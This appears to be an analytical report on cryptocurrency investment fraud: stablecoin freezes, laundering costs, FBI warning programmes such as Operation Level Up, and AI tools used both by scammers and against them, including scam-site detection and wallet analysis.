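A stablecoin issuer can freeze stolen tokens even when the thief is in a country that will not arrest him. *StableAML* (2026), a study on detecting suspicious wallets, cites estimates that issuers have frozen over $4 billion in the stablecoin USDT and more than $1 billion in its rival USDC. These totals cover many kinds of crime. In one fraud case, the U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia sought the forfeiture of 225 million USDT. The complaint describes thefts from over 430 suspected victims, and investigators traced the money through what it calls a "convoluted web" of accounts.

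Other freezes come too late. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines freezes on the Ethereum blockchain up to August 2025. At least 7.3% of the frozen USDT addresses and 18.7% of the frozen USDC addresses were already empty when the freeze took effect. These percentages understate the problem because they leave out addresses that thieves had only partly emptied. In the Missouri case, the frozen address still held 14% of what it had received.

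US authorities are freezing more than they used to. The Scam Center Strike Force, a federal team that targets fraud from Southeast Asia, had frozen or seized over $580 million by late February 2026, according to the IRS's *D.C. Scam Center Strike Force seizures of cryptocurrency* (2026). By 9 September the total was about $938 million, according to the Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026). That is an increase of about $55 million a month, roughly 9% of the approximately $600 million a month that Americans reported losing to fake cryptocurrency investments in 2025. Some of the frozen money probably came from older thefts or from victims abroad, and victims have not necessarily got it back.

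In November 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, gave a far larger total, saying that the bureau's operation against scam centres had seized nearly $17 billion, according to the Justice Department (2026). That is more than twice what Americans reported losing to fake cryptocurrency investments in 2025. A few very large seizures probably account for most of it, so it is a poor measure of how often an ordinary gang loses its money.

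### Why cashing out is harder to scale

An AI model can write each additional message as cheaply as the first, and a kit can copy a website almost for free. But laundering costs rise with the amount stolen, because launderers charge a percentage. At a 10% fee, a gang that uses AI to double its monthly revenue from $1.2 million to $2.4 million would see its monthly laundering bill rise from $120,000 to $240,000.

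Cashing out also depends on people and companies that a gang can't copy. Someone has to accept the tokens and hand over ordinary money. At a regulated exchange, the gang needs an account in somebody's name, and the exchange can limit withdrawals or close the account. To cash out more, the gang has to either open more accounts, which requires more identities, or send more money through each one, which attracts attention.

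This means that cashing out adds to the cost of fraud but doesn't put a fixed limit on it. The guarantee marketplaces handled tens of billions of dollars, much of it laundered money, so gangs have been able to find launderers for very large sums. If AI helped gangs steal money faster than launderers could move it, launderers should be able to charge more. Tracking the fees they advertise on Telegram would therefore help test whether cashing out is limiting fraud.

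AI may help criminals most when they open accounts. Exchanges usually ask new customers for a photo of an identity document, and many also ask for a live image of their face. Image models can forge the document, and face-swapping software can imitate the person in it. Criminals could use these tools instead of the older method of paying people to open accounts in their own names.

There is little direct evidence that scammers use AI-forged documents to open exchange accounts. The Poipet network used ChatGPT to make images of forged passports, but OpenAI does not link the images to any such account. The scammers may have made them to convince victims that an invented person was real. Even if a perfect forgery gets an account opened, the exchange can still freeze it when the new customer starts receiving large sums from strangers.

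The Brooklyn District Attorney's Office says stolen funds are often impossible to recover because criminals quickly cash them out overseas, so it concentrates on disrupting scams and educating the public.

### Warning victims before the next payment

A warning can save money that a victim has not yet sent. In early 2024 the FBI launched Operation Level Up, which uses complaint data to find people being defrauded through fake cryptocurrency investments. It has notified over 8,000 victims and reduced their losses by over $500 million, according to the FBI's annual report for 2025, as summarised in KTVU's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report*.

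The FBI estimates that notifying 3,780 people in 2025 saved them $225.8 million, or about $60,000 each. Bitcoin Magazine's *American crypto fraud topped 11 billion* describes two of these cases, in which agents stopped a man from cashing in $750,000 of his retirement savings and a woman from selling her home to make a $500,000 "investment".

These savings are estimates of what people would otherwise have paid. Some would have run out of money or become suspicious on their own, as B.D. did in the Ohio case when the fraudsters demanded tax. But 78% of those notified in 2025 did not know they were being defrauded, so many would probably have kept paying. A.H., another victim in that case, could have avoided more than $413,000 in fees if she had been warned when she first tried to withdraw.

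Level Up's estimated savings for 2025 equal about 3% of the $7.2 billion that Americans reported losing to fake cryptocurrency investments that year. By November 2026 the FBI was reporting that over 11,000 people had been warned and more than $690 million in losses prevented. The Justice Department credits these results to a newer initiative, Operation Blackout. The new totals probably include Level Up's earlier results, because both sets of figures work out at about $63,000 per person.

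Investigators can use seized servers to find victims and warn them. The Brooklyn District Attorney's Office took over a scam's email servers, identified everyone the scammers were writing to and emailed more than 1,200 victims to tell them to stop paying. The warnings may have protected more money than shutting down the websites, since the scammers could have sent the same victims a new link.

Criminals also use AI to imitate the people who give these warnings. Bîzgă (2026) reports in *Lost money to a scam?* that fraudsters are using fake FBI identities and AI-generated videos to approach earlier victims and promise to recover their money. A victim who has heard about these scams may hang up on a real agent.

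### AI used against scams

AI can find scam sites that blocklists miss. Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) built *ReDence*, a system in which two small models explore a suspicious site, check its claims against other sources and write a report on the evidence. In 28 days in October 2026 it identified 4,042 new scam sites of 17 kinds, including many unrelated to cryptocurrency. At least 71% were on none of the four blocklists the researchers checked.

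The reports may also help get sites removed. Staff at twelve domain providers said the evidence helped them check cases more efficiently. The reports could therefore be more useful than the complaints in the *INFERMAL* experiment, most of which concerned sites that registrars may already have known about.

Kaur and colleagues report an accuracy of over 96%, but about half of the sites in their test were scams. On the open web the proportion is much lower. If one site in 100 were a scam, and the system judged 96% of both scam and honest sites correctly, only about one in five of the sites it flagged would be a scam. Someone still has to check each flagged site before taking it down, so a report that includes the evidence is more useful than a score alone.

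Exchanges and banks can also use AI to examine payments. This can catch romance-baiting scams that message filters miss, because the scammer has to ask for money eventually, however innocent the conversation looks. A model could flag a customer who suddenly sends most of their savings to an unfamiliar address, and the exchange could delay the transfer while it checks.

Thieves can create a new wallet address for each victim at no cost, so the address may have no suspicious history when the first payment arrives. *StableAML* uses patterns in how wallets move money, which can reveal an address that is on no list, but some of these patterns appear only after the victim has paid. According to the study, freezes prompt offenders to pass money through more wallets. The study's data mix phishing, hacking and sanctions cases, so a model trained on them may be better at recognising laundering than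 at recognising the first payment in a romance-baiting scam.

People can ask a chatbot whether a message is a scam, and OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that they used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to run them. This suggests that many people find ChatGPT useful for checking suspicious messages, but it does not show that ChatGPT prevents more harm than it causes.

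The estimate compares how often people use ChatGPT to check for scams with how often scammers use it, but it doesn't measure the money saved or lost. In a hypothetical example, people make 3 million checks and scammers make 1 million requests. If one check in 1,000 prevents a $2,000 loss, users save $6 million. If one scam request in 10,000 enables a $100,000 theft that would otherwise have failed, victims lose $10 million.

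Many checks also prevent no loss, because the user would have ignored the message anyway or has already paid. OpenAI can also count only the scam requests it recognises. The ratio of checks to scam requests could rise as fraud got worse, because people who receive more scam messages have more to check. To measure the benefit, OpenAI would need to know how many people asked before paying, received the right answer and kept their money as a result.
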